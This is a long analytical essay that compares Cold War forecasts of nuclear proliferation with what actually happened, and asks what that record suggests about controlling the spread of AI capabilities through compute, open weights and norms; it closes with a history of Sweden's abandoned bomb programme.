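# Nuclear proliferation forecasts and outcomes as an analogy for the spread of AI capabilities

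## What it takes to acquire a bomb or an AI model

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that lacked them. In the early 1960s, most of the officials and academics who studied it expected many more states to acquire the weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s; nine have them today. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) see that difference as evidence that people can keep a dangerous technology from spreading. They also use "proliferation" to mean the spread of dangerous AI capabilities, such as helping a novice make a pathogen or break into a power grid, from the companies that first develop them to others.

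*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. Critics often object that the two technologies differ too much. Hatz replies that the differences can be instructive, for example by showing that a policy that worked on uranium would fail on software. Either way, the comparison depends on what a newcomer has to do to acquire a bomb or an AI model.

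### The bomb

A nuclear weapon requires a design, fissile material and a means of delivery. The fissile material must be either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium.

Designing an atomic bomb is easier than building one. The Carnegie Endowment (2001), a Washington think tank, judged that most states could design an early type. Turning that design into a weapon an army would rely on still takes a technical team, special facilities and money.

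The material is much harder to obtain. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that weapons need. Enrichment raises that share to between 3.5 and 5 per cent for a typical power reactor and to 90 per cent or more for weapons-grade uranium. It is slow and expensive because the isotopes are so alike, chemically and physically, that they are difficult to separate. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a state has to produce it by irradiating uranium in a reactor and then extract it from the spent fuel, which is so radioactive that the work requires heavily shielded plants and remote handling. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) identifies the lack of such material as the main constraint on building nuclear weapons.

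Most of the money spent on the first bomb project went to producing the material for the bombs. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the United States had spent about $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, before adjusting for inflation. Oak Ridge, the uranium enrichment site in Tennessee, took $1.19 billion, and Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, took $390 million, together about 84 per cent of the total. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, took $74 million, or about 4 per cent. A later entrant would not have to spend as much, because the Americans paid for three enrichment methods at once without knowing which would work. Still, the largest of the three enrichment plants alone cost about seven times as much as Los Alamos.

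A bomb program is too large to hide easily. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that other states can notice reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists moving across borders. Delivering the weapon is also hard to hide, since it requires an aircraft or a missile and exporting states restrict the trade in missile technology.

Klyman and Piliero also draw too sharp a line between peaceful and military nuclear work. The Union of Concerned Scientists warns that operators could reconfigure a commercial enrichment plant to make weapons uranium. The Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, leaves room for civilian enrichment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore applies safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting that should reveal any diversion of nuclear material. A state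 can follow every rule and still come close to a bomb. Having the technical means to build one without having done so is called nuclear latency.

### The AI model

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of connected processing units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. To train a model, developers run huge amounts of text, images or audio through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output. The finished weights are stored in a computer file, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model.

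*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts worked on, describes two main stages of training. Pre-training gives the model its general knowledge and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, developers refine the model with further examples and feedback, which takes less computing power (usually called compute) but much more labour. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

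Running a trained model for a single user also takes compute, but far less than training it. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, or it can publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run. A rival without the weights can use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs to gain much of that model's ability at lower cost. The lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its appearance in a follower's or open-weight model.

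Know-how is widespread for both nuclear weapons and AI models, but making either one also requires an expensive physical input. Klyman and Piliero regard this as the one important similarity, since a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium and an advanced model requires advanced chips. But fissile material goes into the bomb, while chips do not become part of the model. After training, the chips can be reused, and the weights can be sent anywhere a file can.

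### Being able and being willing

Denis Healey, who later became Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it had the physical ability. He had only a few cases to judge from. If he was right, forecasters could predict proliferation by counting the states that have reactors and engineers.

Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, quotes Healey in a 2023 essay for the magazine Asterisk and argues that he was wrong. Robichaud says there are so few nuclear states because the great majority of countries weighed the benefits and drawbacks of the bomb and decided against it, and nearly all kept to that decision. About two dozen countries retain some nuclear latency.

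A state may lack the bomb because it cannot get one or because it does not want one, and other governments can influence both. They can restrict supply by making material and equipment hard to obtain, for instance through export controls. They can reduce demand by giving the state less reason to want the weapon. The main example is a security guarantee, an ally's promise to defend the state. Sanctions fall between the two, since they penalize a state for using its centrifuges but leave the centrifuges in place.

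The number of nuclear states alone is not enough to determine whether restrictions on supply or weak demand did more to limit proliferation. If restrictions on supply were the main cause, the nuclear record is encouraging for efforts to keep advanced chips from people who want them. If the main cause was that most states did not want the bomb enough, the record offers much less support for those efforts.

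### The analogy as an argument

Set out in steps, the case for carrying the nuclear experience over to AI runs as follows:

1. In the early 1960s, well-informed people expected nuclear weapons to spread to many states.
2. The weapons spread to only a few.
3. Identifiable brakes explain the difference.
4. Similar brakes could hold dangerous AI capabilities among a small number of developers.
5. The caution of those few developers would then matter more than anything else.

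The historical claims are the firmer part, although people who think brakes on proliferation explain the outcome do not all list the same ones. *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (2020), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, credits treaties, American commitments to allies and tough penalties for states that are caught. It also gives new reasons to doubt that the record will last. Robichaud, in Asterisk, has a similar list but adds the norm against acquiring the bomb, which he thinks may have mattered more than the rest. He also believes that the brakes reinforced one another. If so, the lesson is harder to apply to AI, because a brake copied without the others may not work.

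Robichaud thinks compute is the likely counterpart of fissile material, because the clusters of chips that train large models are big enough to locate and observe. Several proposals for AI modelled on the nuclear regime also treat compute this way. He leaves open whether a norm like the nuclear taboo could emerge for AI. He notes that the taboo grew out of visible suffering at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that AI promises large civilian benefits that few people would want to give up.

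*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that influencing which advanced systems get built, and how they spread, becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. That is a good reason to want few developers, but not a reason to expect those few to be careful. The nuclear precedent is discouraging here, because the constraints that limited the number of nuclear states did much less to limit the arsenals of the leading ones. Robichaud puts the American and Soviet arsenals at 57,000 weapons when the Cold War ended.

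### The record as a warning about forecasts

Some people instead conclude from the same history that forecasts of rapid spread deserve distrust. Their argument rests only on experts having wrongly predicted that a frightening technology would soon be everywhere, so it does not depend on chips being like uranium.

In *Predicting Proliferation*, Yusuf (2009) surveyed forecasts by intelligence agencies and independent experts since the start of the Cold War and found them persistently inaccurate and mostly too pessimistic. *Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas 2011) argues that the errors did not cancel out partly because American experts and policy makers shared a "proliferation paradigm", a view of the nuclear past and future that governed what they noticed. If so, agreement among forecasters was weaker evidence than it seemed, because they had not reached their views independently. Anyone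 who cites a consensus about the spread of AI should check for the same lack of independence.

Forecasters have underestimated the speed of proliferation as well as overestimated it. Robichaud recounts that a 1949 American intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one within months of the report. Robichaud also says that the United States and the Soviet Union began to cooperate against proliferation because they expected a wave of it. If so, the forecasts helped to prevent the spread they predicted, and the fact that they were wrong would be a poor reason to ignore the next warning.

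Forecasters of AI's spread also have a series of recent cases to draw on, which nuclear forecasters lacked. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, neither of whom is an alarmist, write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that publicly available models are currently a few months behind the leading ones at most.

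### Three questions

Whether the argument in five steps survives the move from bombs to AI depends on the answers to three questions.

A bomb plainly requires a scarce input, but sources seem to disagree about whether AI does. Klyman and Piliero count chips as a finite physical input, with more than two thirds of the world's computing power under American and Chinese control, while Kapoor and Narayanan say that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, resolves much of this conflict by distinguishing the best model of the day from a fixed level of ability. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so compute is scarce at the frontier, but the cost of matching any fixed level falls quickly once someone has reached it. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount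 of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. A dangerous capability is a fixed level of ability, so the important question is how long the compute needed to reach it stays scarce.

Most states that could have built the bomb chose not to, and many received an ally's protection in exchange. AI, by contrast, is a product that companies want to sell and customers want to buy. Klyman and Piliero report that firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. A security guarantee is unlikely to persuade a company to leave its market. It is easier to imagine a narrower norm, under which developers might abstain from publishing the weights of their most dangerous models. That norm would have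 to bind nearly everyone, though, because published weights can be copied.

Each additional bomb needs its own fissile material, which is why the Union of Concerned Scientists treats a state's stock as an indicator of how far its arsenal could grow. A model's weights can be duplicated by copying a file, though running the copy still takes chips. Bengio and colleagues note that newer systems, which work through a problem in steps before answering, need more compute in use than earlier ones did. Once the weights are released, nobody can recall them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of a released model as international and irreversible, and its safeguards as fairly easy for users to remove. If bombs could have been copied and released in this way, a single state willing to release one would have undone the restraint of all the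 others.

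## The forecasts of the 1960s and the outcome

Well-informed people in the early 1960s had different expectations about the spread of nuclear weapons. Some counted the states that could build a bomb, while others tried to judge which of those states would. Later writers often quote a count of capable states as though it were a prediction, and some have also misread Kennedy's remark about 15 to 25 states.

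### The secret estimates, 1957 to 1961

In 1957 only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons, and American officials referred to the "fourth country" problem when they discussed who would be next. After France tested a bomb in February 1960, they spoke of the "Nth country" problem instead, since nobody knew how many more would follow. Every year or so, the CIA addressed the question in a National Intelligence Estimate, a secret paper giving the joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies. *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005), published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, collects the declassified estimates from the first ten years.

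The June 1957 estimate listed up to ten countries with the potential to make at least a few weapons. The analysts were nearly certain that "an increasing number of countries" would have the bomb within a decade. According to Yusuf, they thought Canada, France and Sweden could build weapons in that time with their own resources, though Canada had the least wish to. West Germany, or several European states working together, might do so towards the end of that period, and Japan might start a slow program. They ranked China, Israel and Australia lowest and thought they would need major foreign help to make even one weapon by 1967.

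By the summer of 1967 France, China and Israel had the bomb. The analysts correctly predicted that more countries would get it, but they were wrong about most of the countries they named. They were also right that China and Israel would need help, since China received Soviet assistance for several years and Israel got its reactor from France.

The 1960 estimate forecast that no country would follow France straight away. It put the time needed to cross the nuclear threshold at seven or eight years for Sweden, six to eight for West Germany, and three to six for a joint European project. It also listed seven countries that would be able to build a bomb but showed no interest in one: Italy, Norway, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and Belgium. None of the seven has built one. The estimate included a possible Chinese test between 1962 and 1964, and China tested a device on 16 October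 1964.

The next estimate, the State Department's *Nuclear Weapons and Delivery Capabilities of Free World Countries* (1961), shows their method most clearly, though it left out the communist states. The analysts first rated 14 countries on uranium supply, nuclear research, nuclear power and industrial capacity. They then estimated how long most of them would need to build a first device after deciding to do so, which was one or two years for Canada and five or six for Italy, India and Japan. Finally, they considered which countries were likely to make that decision, based on alliances, military needs, prestige, cost and opposition at home.

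Canada had the top mark in three of the four categories. Israel had no uranium, no nuclear power program yet and the lowest mark for industry. The analysts nevertheless concluded that Israel might already have decided to develop nuclear weapons and that Canada was unlikely to start, and they were right about both.

### An index of industrial capacity

The National Planning Association, a private American policy group, published *The Nth Country Problem and Arms Control* in 1960. Yusuf calls it the most systematic work of its time on the question. The report used indices of technical and industrial capability to sort countries into tiers. It rated 12 countries in the top tier as able to produce two to four plutonium weapons within five years: Belgium, Canada, China, Czechoslovakia, France, East Germany, West Germany, Japan, Sweden, India, Italy and Switzerland. Eight more had the money and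 the political will but too few trained people (Australia, Austria, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, the Netherlands, Poland and Yugoslavia). Another six had the technical capacity but not the money (Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Norway, Spain and South Africa).

The index's tiers contained 26 countries in total, including France, which had already tested a bomb. The index mostly measured whether a country could build a bomb, so it put Czechoslovakia and East Germany in the top tier, although the Soviet Union would not have let either of them try. Israel was not in any of the tiers.

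Two British writers, Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, paid more attention to what governments wanted. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1962) they gave the year each of ten countries could have a bomb and described the mood there. They found a pronuclear mood only in China and West Germany, though the West Germans were looking for an arrangement with their allies. Beaton and Maddox thought the right incentives could deter the others, and they cited India, Sweden, Israel and Canada as capable states that had chosen to abstain, though India and Israel later built the bomb.

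### McNamara's memo and Kennedy's press conference

On 12 February 1963, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara sent President Kennedy a secret memo about the spread of nuclear weapons with and without a test ban. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) lists the eight states that McNamara thought might acquire the weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. McNamara added that many more could follow soon afterwards because the cost might fall by a factor of two to five.

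Lavoy also reproduces a table from the memo that does not quite match the list. The table omits South Africa and gives Australia's date for a first test as "unclear". The eight countries it shows as six years or less from a test include Canada and Italy instead. McNamara also rated each country's motivation, which people who quote the memo tend to leave out. He rated it high only for China and for France, which already had the bomb. He rated Israel and the United Arab Republic (Egypt) moderate to high and West Germany moderate. The rest were low, very low or unclear, though he noted that India and Japan might change their minds depending on what China did.

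Kennedy told the press on 21 March that he was "haunted by the feeling that by 1970" there might be "ten nuclear powers instead of four, and by 1975 fifteen or twenty" (Gard, 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). In a later answer he said he could see "the possibility" that 15, 20 or even 25 countries would have nuclear weapons at some point in the 1970s (Gard, 2012).

These figures include the four states that already had the bomb, but Yusuf reports them as 15 to 25 *new* nuclear states. Kennedy mentioned at most 21 newcomers. He was arguing for a test ban and describing a possibility he wanted to prevent, and he did not tell the public that most of the countries in McNamara's table had little motivation to build the bomb.

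The memo can only have been part of the basis for Kennedy's forecast, although Lavoy believes Kennedy based the forecast on it. McNamara's eight newcomers and the four existing nuclear states make 12 by 1973, well short of Kennedy's 15 or 20 by 1975, and only McNamara's vaguer remark about many more countries could account for the difference. Kennedy had also used numbers of this size before McNamara held office. In a debate with Richard Nixon in October 1960, he spoke of China and 10 to 20 other countries becoming nuclear powers.

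### The secret estimates of 1963 and 1964

Three months after the press conference, the intelligence agencies finished a new estimate, the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963). They again found eight countries, besides France, with the resources to develop a nuclear force within ten years. Lavoy, writing before the CIA released the names, presumed that these countries were the eight on McNamara's list. The text released in February 2026 names Canada and Italy in place of Australia and South Africa, so the eight are the countries closest to a test in McNamara's table.

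The agencies believed only China had started a weapons program. They expected Israel to try within several years unless outside pressure stopped it. The other six (India, Japan, Sweden, Canada, Italy and West Germany) had so far kept to peaceful work, and the analysts thought the obstacles to a weapons program in most of them were political. Canada, for example, could easily have built a bomb, but no Canadian party wanted one. The analysts concluded that nuclear weapons would not spread widely in the next ten years. This was nearly the opposite of McNamara's forecast, although Yusuf writes that the estimate repeated it.

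The estimate also gives a reason to doubt that a cheaper bomb would lead many countries to build one. The CIA put the cost of a minimal program, one or two crude weapons a year, at $140 million to $180 million up to the first test, which many countries could afford. But France wanted weapons that the Soviet Union would take seriously, and it had spent about $2.5 billion on its nuclear program by the end of 1962, with years of spending still ahead. The analysts thought that the cost of such a force would deter most European governments and that these governments would see no use in a token one.

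The Wilson Center's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's* describes the next estimate, which came in October 1964, five days after China's test. The analysts again expected no widespread proliferation over the coming decade. They gave better than even odds that India would decide to build nuclear weapons within a few years and less than even odds that Sweden would.

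The analysts did worse on Israel than they had in 1963, because they now thought its leaders had probably not decided whether to build nuclear weapons. The historian Avner Cohen has since shown that David Ben-Gurion, Israel's prime minister, had taken the basic decisions in 1962. According to Cohen, Israel had two weapons on the eve of the June 1967 war. India took almost ten years to test a device. Even so, the broad forecast for the decade was right. Only China and Israel acquired nuclear weapons between June 1963 and June 1973, and they were the two states that the 1963 analysts had singled out.

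### From China's test to India's

After China, a poor country, tested a bomb, American forecasters focused less on Europe and more on the developing world. In January 1966 the intelligence agencies named India and Israel as the serious contenders. They thought Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa were the states most likely to want the bomb in the next decade, but that all three would need substantial outside help. Four of these five countries went on to build nuclear weapons, a higher share than on any of the longer lists. According to Lavoy, the analysts judged South Africa's motives correctly but underestimated how much it could do on its own.

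Leonard Beaton, who had been relatively optimistic in 1962, was far gloomier in his 1966 book *Must the Bomb Spread?* He projected that eight more states could acquire nuclear weapons between 1975 and 1985: Canada, Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, Italy, Egypt, Pakistan and South Africa. Sixteen others, including Greece, Turkey, Indonesia and Mexico, could follow by 1995, for a total of 32 nuclear states. He acknowledged that arms control agreements might change this course. Yusuf considers Beaton's scenario perhaps the most pessimistic of the Cold War.

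India's test in 1974 renewed pessimism about proliferation. In December 1975 a CIA study named ten more countries with both the potential and the incentive to develop nuclear explosives: Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, Iran, Egypt and Spain. According to the study, there was "no hope of preventing nuclear proliferation", and the United States could at most delay the newcomers and space them out.

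### The scorecard

Gard counted nine states with nuclear weapons in 2012, and the same nine have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have all built a bomb or a nuclear device since France did. The table compares the main lists with that record, counting India from its 1974 test.

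| Forecast | Possible newcomers named | Had the bomb by the forecast's date | Ever built one |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association, 1960 | 25 | China (by 1965) | China, India, South Africa |
| McNamara, February 1963 | 8 | China, Israel (by 1973) | China, Israel, India, South Africa |
| CIA, June 1963 | 8 able, 2 expected to try | China, Israel (by 1973) | China, Israel, India |
| Beaton, 1966 | 24 | Pakistan, probably (by 1995) | Pakistan, South Africa |
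| CIA, December 1975 | 10 | No date given | Pakistan, South Africa |

Of the eight countries on McNamara's list, two had the bomb within his ten years and two more built it later. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never did. His list omitted Pakistan and North Korea, which both eventually built it. The CIA's 1975 list was less accurate. It was right about two of ten countries and also omitted North Korea, which is on none of the lists in the table. Kennedy's totals were too high. He gave ten nuclear powers for 1970, when there were six, and 15 or 20 for 1975, when there were seven, even counting India's single device.

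The forecasters look better when judged by which countries they suspected. McNamara named four of the six states that have built weapons since France, and Yusuf says that every eventual nuclear state had been on somebody's list of suspects. That is a modest achievement, given how long the lists were. The planners of 1960 named 25 countries besides France and still left out three of the six.

### Errors in the other direction

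Forecasters who overestimated how many states would get nuclear weapons could still predict a particular state's first test too late. In August 1949 a CIA report put the first Soviet test in mid-1953, and the Soviet Union carried out the test five days after the report went out.

The 1963 analysts expected China's first test in late 1964 or later, which was about right, but they assumed that China would use plutonium from a small reactor they had seen in photographs. They thought highly enriched uranium would not be ready before 1966, and more probably not until 1968 or 1969. The device China exploded in October 1964 used highly enriched uranium, so their date was right partly by luck. Yusuf adds that virtually no one expected India to test again in 1998 and declare itself a nuclear state.

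The forecasters of the 1960s counted only the states that would acquire nuclear weapons, but some states have since given them up. South Africa started a crash program in 1973 and built six weapons that aircraft could deliver. Its government ended the program in 1989 and dismantled the weapons, which President F. W. de Klerk announced in March 1993. Pelopidas (2011) notes in *The Oracles of Proliferation* that American intelligence remained suspicious long after international inspectors had finished their work.

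Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan became independent in 1991 with large parts of the Soviet arsenal on their soil. Ukraine had the third-largest stock of nuclear weapons in the world and Kazakhstan the fourth. In May 1992 all three signed the Lisbon Protocol, agreeing to give up the weapons, and the last were gone by 1996. It is debatable whether the three were ever fully nuclear states. Ukraine would have needed the launch codes and the ability to choose new targets, and it had no test site. Pelopidas does not call the three proliferators, because they inherited the weapons and did not seek them.

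If they do count, the number of nuclear states fell sharply in the 1990s. Pelopidas makes it ten in 1991 and six in 1996, or eleven and seven with India. (He leaves out Pakistan, which did not test until 1998.)

### Why the counts were too high

Yusuf's main explanation is that forecasters treated technology as the driving force and neglected intent. This fits both the planners' 1960 index and Denis Healey's remark that no country had resisted making the bomb once it could. Pelopidas calls this belief "capacity determinism" and cites the record against it. Even on the most pessimistic count, 39 states have done nuclear work that might have led to a bomb. Of these, 28 gave up and ten succeeded.

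One of his supporting arguments, that having a research reactor does not make a state more likely to build a bomb, is weaker. He says that among states that stopped their nuclear activities, more stopped after acquiring a reactor than before. But that comparison leaves out the states that continued, and judging whether a reactor matters requires knowing how many of those had reactors and how many did not.

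Some forecasters ignored intent, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because others considered it. The analysts of 1961 and 1963 treated capability and intent as separate questions and forecast well. In 1975 the CIA also claimed to be naming states with an incentive to build a weapon, but eight of the ten never built one. A decade later the National Intelligence Council, which oversees the American estimates, judged that the incentives of leaders in developing countries had "not been as strong as once thought", and that the costs of a weapon had risen while the expected gains had shrunk. The later forecasters had therefore considered what governments wanted but overestimated their desire for a weapon.

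The gloomiest forecasts tended to come just after a nuclear test, which suggests a further reason. Beaton turned pessimistic after China's test, and the CIA and many academics did so after India's. Each time, people reasoned that one new nuclear state would frighten its neighbours into building their own bombs. In 1977 Lewis Dunn and William Overholt described five such chains, one of which ran from India and Pakistan through the Middle East and possibly as far as Brazil and Argentina.

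Pelopidas uses Egypt as a counterexample to the idea that proliferation sets off chain reactions. Egypt began a military nuclear program in the 1950s, when it was stronger than Israel in conventional arms and Israel's program was hardly known. By the early 1970s Egypt had lost the 1967 war and knew far more about Israel's program, and no one has shown that it had a Soviet promise of protection. It gave up its nuclear ambitions anyway. Pelopidas concludes that there is little evidence for chain reactions, which seems too strong. American analysts expected China's test to push India towards the bomb and an Indian program to push Pakistan, and both countries did build one. That chain has not continued past Pakistan so far, and Japan, which the analysts also thought might react to China, has not built a bomb.

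### The word "proliferation"

Pelopidas thinks the vocabulary misled people. Writers in the 1950s spoke of the "dissemination" of nuclear weapons. In April 1961 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter borrowed "proliferation" from biology. The word had meant the growth of cells by budding or division since the 1860s and had become associated with cancer in the early twentieth century.

Pelopidas finds three misleading ideas in the metaphor of "proliferation". Cells multiply by themselves, so the word suggests that the bomb spreads automatically once the technology exists, without any political decision. Each cell division leads to more, which suggests a chain reaction. The metaphor also likens the spread of the bomb to a disease, which suggests that someone outside must step in to treat it. In his view, this leads governments to concentrate on cutting off supply and give too little attention to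 why a state would want the weapon or give it up. He would go back to "dissemination", though he admits that changing the word would not be enough.

The dates suggest that the word "proliferation" was not the source of the mistake. Healey's remark, the planners' index and Kennedy's debate with Nixon all date from 1960, the year before Wohlstetter's article. The CIA's analysts used the word in the title of their 1963 estimate but explained why they expected little proliferation. The metaphor may have helped the mistake to last, and Pelopidas has better evidence for this in how experts reacted to good news. After American forces found no weapons in Iraq in 2003, for instance, experts first proposed that Iraq had moved them to Syria or destroyed them just before the invasion.

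### Did the warnings defeat themselves?

Carl Robichaud suggests that the forecasts helped to prevent the spread they predicted, and Kennedy hoped for something like this. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In November 1964 President Johnson announced a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense. Within three months it reported that the world was fast approaching a point of no return. Gard says that the report laid the basis for American leadership in negotiating the Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968. Lavoy says that Johnson made nonproliferation a top priority and that proliferation slowed considerably as a result.

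The agencies had already forecast slow proliferation in June 1963, before the test ban and the committee existed and five years before the treaty. Their analysts thought a test ban and a nonproliferation agreement might help, but did not count on either. They attributed the restraint of capable states to opposition at home or abroad, cost and the lack of a strong motive. Their forecast for the next ten years came true, so the effect of Kennedy's warning isn't needed to explain why there were six nuclear states in 1973 and not 15.

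Specific measures do not look decisive in those years either. In 1964 an interagency committee on atomic intelligence judged that the extra cost of testing underground was unlikely to deter a government that wanted the bomb. The CIA thought the test ban would still be a political and psychological deterrent, except to China, France and Israel. India, whose prime minister had promised to join the ban, exploded its device underground.

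Kennedy also wanted a joint Atlantic nuclear force, partly to reduce West Germany's desire for its own weapons. The allies never created the force, but West Germany still did not build a bomb. The National Security Archive notes that historians dispute the Gilpatric report's importance and that George Bunn, who helped negotiate the treaty, does not mention the report in his account of the treaty's origins.

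The case is stronger for the years after 1973. In 1975 a CIA author thought international regulation could not work. Ten years later the National Intelligence Council found that the nonproliferation regime had become a strong force, largely because the two superpowers and other suppliers cooperated to lead it. Fear of a wave of new nuclear states was surely one reason they did so. The Council also cited a cause unrelated to anyone's warnings, the loss of much of nuclear power's earlier appeal.

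Pelopidas cautions against crediting the warnings too readily for the bomb's limited spread. He says that people who believe spread is inevitable hope their alarm will act as a "self-denying prophecy". They see past policies as at least a partial success even if the bomb spreads, because that shows they were right to worry, and they take a lack of spread as a sign that the worry worked. The secret estimates are useful here because they recorded in advance what was expected to happen under the restraints then in place.

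Those authors did not think the restraints were permanent. They expected that within a few years several of the eight countries would have every facility a weapons program needed. If the restraints then stopped working, they wrote, the number of nuclear states could rise rapidly. The low number depended on governments that could build the bomb continuing to decide against it.

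## Sweden: able to build the bomb, and stopped

American forecasters put Sweden on almost all their lists of likely nuclear states in the late 1950s and early 1960s. In May 1957 the State Department's intelligence staff thought Sweden would probably have nuclear weapons within ten years, according to Burr's *Questions Pondered by State Department Intelligence in Recently Declassified Reports*. In a joint estimate from September 1961, which the State Department later published, the American intelligence agencies expected no Swedish decision on nuclear weapons before 1963 but thought Sweden could then explode a device by 1965 or 1966.

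Sweden had uranium, good physicists, its own aircraft industry and a hostile superpower across the Baltic. It was neutral and outside NATO, so no ally had promised to defend it. Yet its government never decided to build a bomb, and in 1970 it ratified the NPT.

### A bomb inside a power programme

Eleven days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the Swedish military asked the new National Defence Research Institute what it knew about the weapon. In *Sweden and the Bomb* (2001), a study for the Swedish nuclear regulator, the historian Thomas Jonter used the Institute's declassified files to reconstruct the work that followed.

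In December 1945 Gustaf Ljunggren, who ran the Institute's chemistry department, proposed that Sweden build reactors for energy and get plutonium as a by-product, whereas the Americans had got nuclear energy as a by-product of their weapons. Swedish planners mostly kept to this idea for almost twenty years. It saved money and scarce experts, and politicians could put off deciding whether to build a bomb while the reactors went ahead. But the bomb would depend on decisions that other people made for the sake of cheap electricity.

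In 1947 the government set up the company AB Atomenergi to develop civilian nuclear power, and two years later the company and the Institute agreed to share their research. They chose heavy-water reactors because these can run on natural uranium. Sweden had plenty of uranium, though of low grade, so it would not need to import enriched fuel from a supplier that might forbid military use. The Swedes hoped to buy the heavy water from Norway.

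The Institute studied how to make a bomb five times between 1948 and 1965. In 1950 Torsten Magnusson, the head of its physics department, could say only that a bomb probably held between 10 and 50 kilograms of plutonium. By the end of 1955, after the Americans had released new data at a conference in Geneva, his figure was 6 kilograms, in a weapon weighing about 100 kilograms. He estimated that plants for three bombs a year would cost 250 million kronor to build and 30 million a year to run. The work would take eight to ten years, or perhaps two years less if rushed. The plants for one method of making a uranium bomb would have cost nearly five times as much to build.

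Atomenergi's first reactor started in Stockholm in 1954, and the Institute opened a plutonium laboratory in 1959. A larger heavy-water reactor followed at Ågesta, south of Stockholm, in 1963. Another, at Marviken, never went into operation. Atomenergi also bought land on the west coast for a reprocessing plant to separate plutonium from used fuel, but never built the plant.

In 1962 a working group produced the most thorough plan for the Supreme Commander, the head of the armed forces. It proposed 100 tactical nuclear weapons of 5 to 50 kilotons, which aircraft, missiles or submarines could carry. At the group's estimate of 1.1 to 2 billion kronor, Sweden could afford the weapons, which would take about 5 per cent of the defence budget if it spread the cost over ten years.

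Accounts differ on how close Sweden came to a bomb. A Swedish journalist, Christer Larsson, claimed in the 1980s that by 1965 the country had been six months from its first weapon. Jonter rejects this, but he thinks Sweden could probably have produced a first device within two years. Even that looks optimistic, because in 1965 the military's own planners allowed five and a half years between a decision and production, and an earlier draft had allowed four years for the reprocessing plant alone. The Institute only ever used about 0.7 kilograms of plutonium, roughly an eighth of what one bomb required, and it had borrowed at least some of that from abroad. The Swedes had largely solved the design, but they had no source of fissile material for weapons.

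### The argument at home

Until the mid-1950s only a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists discussed the bomb. In 1954 the Supreme Commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly supported building it. He argued that Sweden could use nuclear weapons against an invading force and that they might deter an attack. The Conservatives soon agreed, and the Liberals leaned the same way without committing themselves. The governing Social Democrats were split.

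Prime Minister Tage Erlander was at first in favour of the bomb. He had studied some physics at university, and he read scientific papers and took advice from an old friend who was a professor of physics. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) treats him as the most important person in the debate. His strongest opponents were in his own party. Inga Thorsson led its women's federation, which campaigned against the bomb, and the foreign minister, Östen Undén, wanted Sweden to work for disarmament.

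In February 1956 Erlander asked the party's board to postpone the decision. He said the government did not yet know enough about the technical side, and that a Swedish bomb would complicate the disarmament talks and probably encourage other countries to build their own. Thorsson and a cabinet minister, Ulla Lindström, walked out in protest, but the board agreed to wait until 1958.

By then the Institute had two programmes ready. The device programme would produce a prototype bomb in 1966, employ 395 staff and cost about 120 million kronor. The protection programme would study how to defend Sweden against other countries' bombs, with 283 staff and about 100 million kronor. In July 1958 parliament chose the protection programme and left open whether Sweden would build a bomb. The small difference in size suggests that the two programmes shared much of their work, since a country has to understand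 a weapon to defend against it.

It is still disputed whether the Institute kept to protection research. In 1960 the government explicitly prohibited research meant to provide technical and economic information for making a bomb. The Institute had ordered detailed plans and costs for a plutonium factory from Atomenergi in 1959, and Atomenergi delivered them in the spring and summer of 1960. A government inquiry in 1987 found that the Institute had always stayed within the rules. Jonter concludes that it went beyond them on a few occasions, and that ministers must have known. From 1962 the government left the prohibition out of its instructions.

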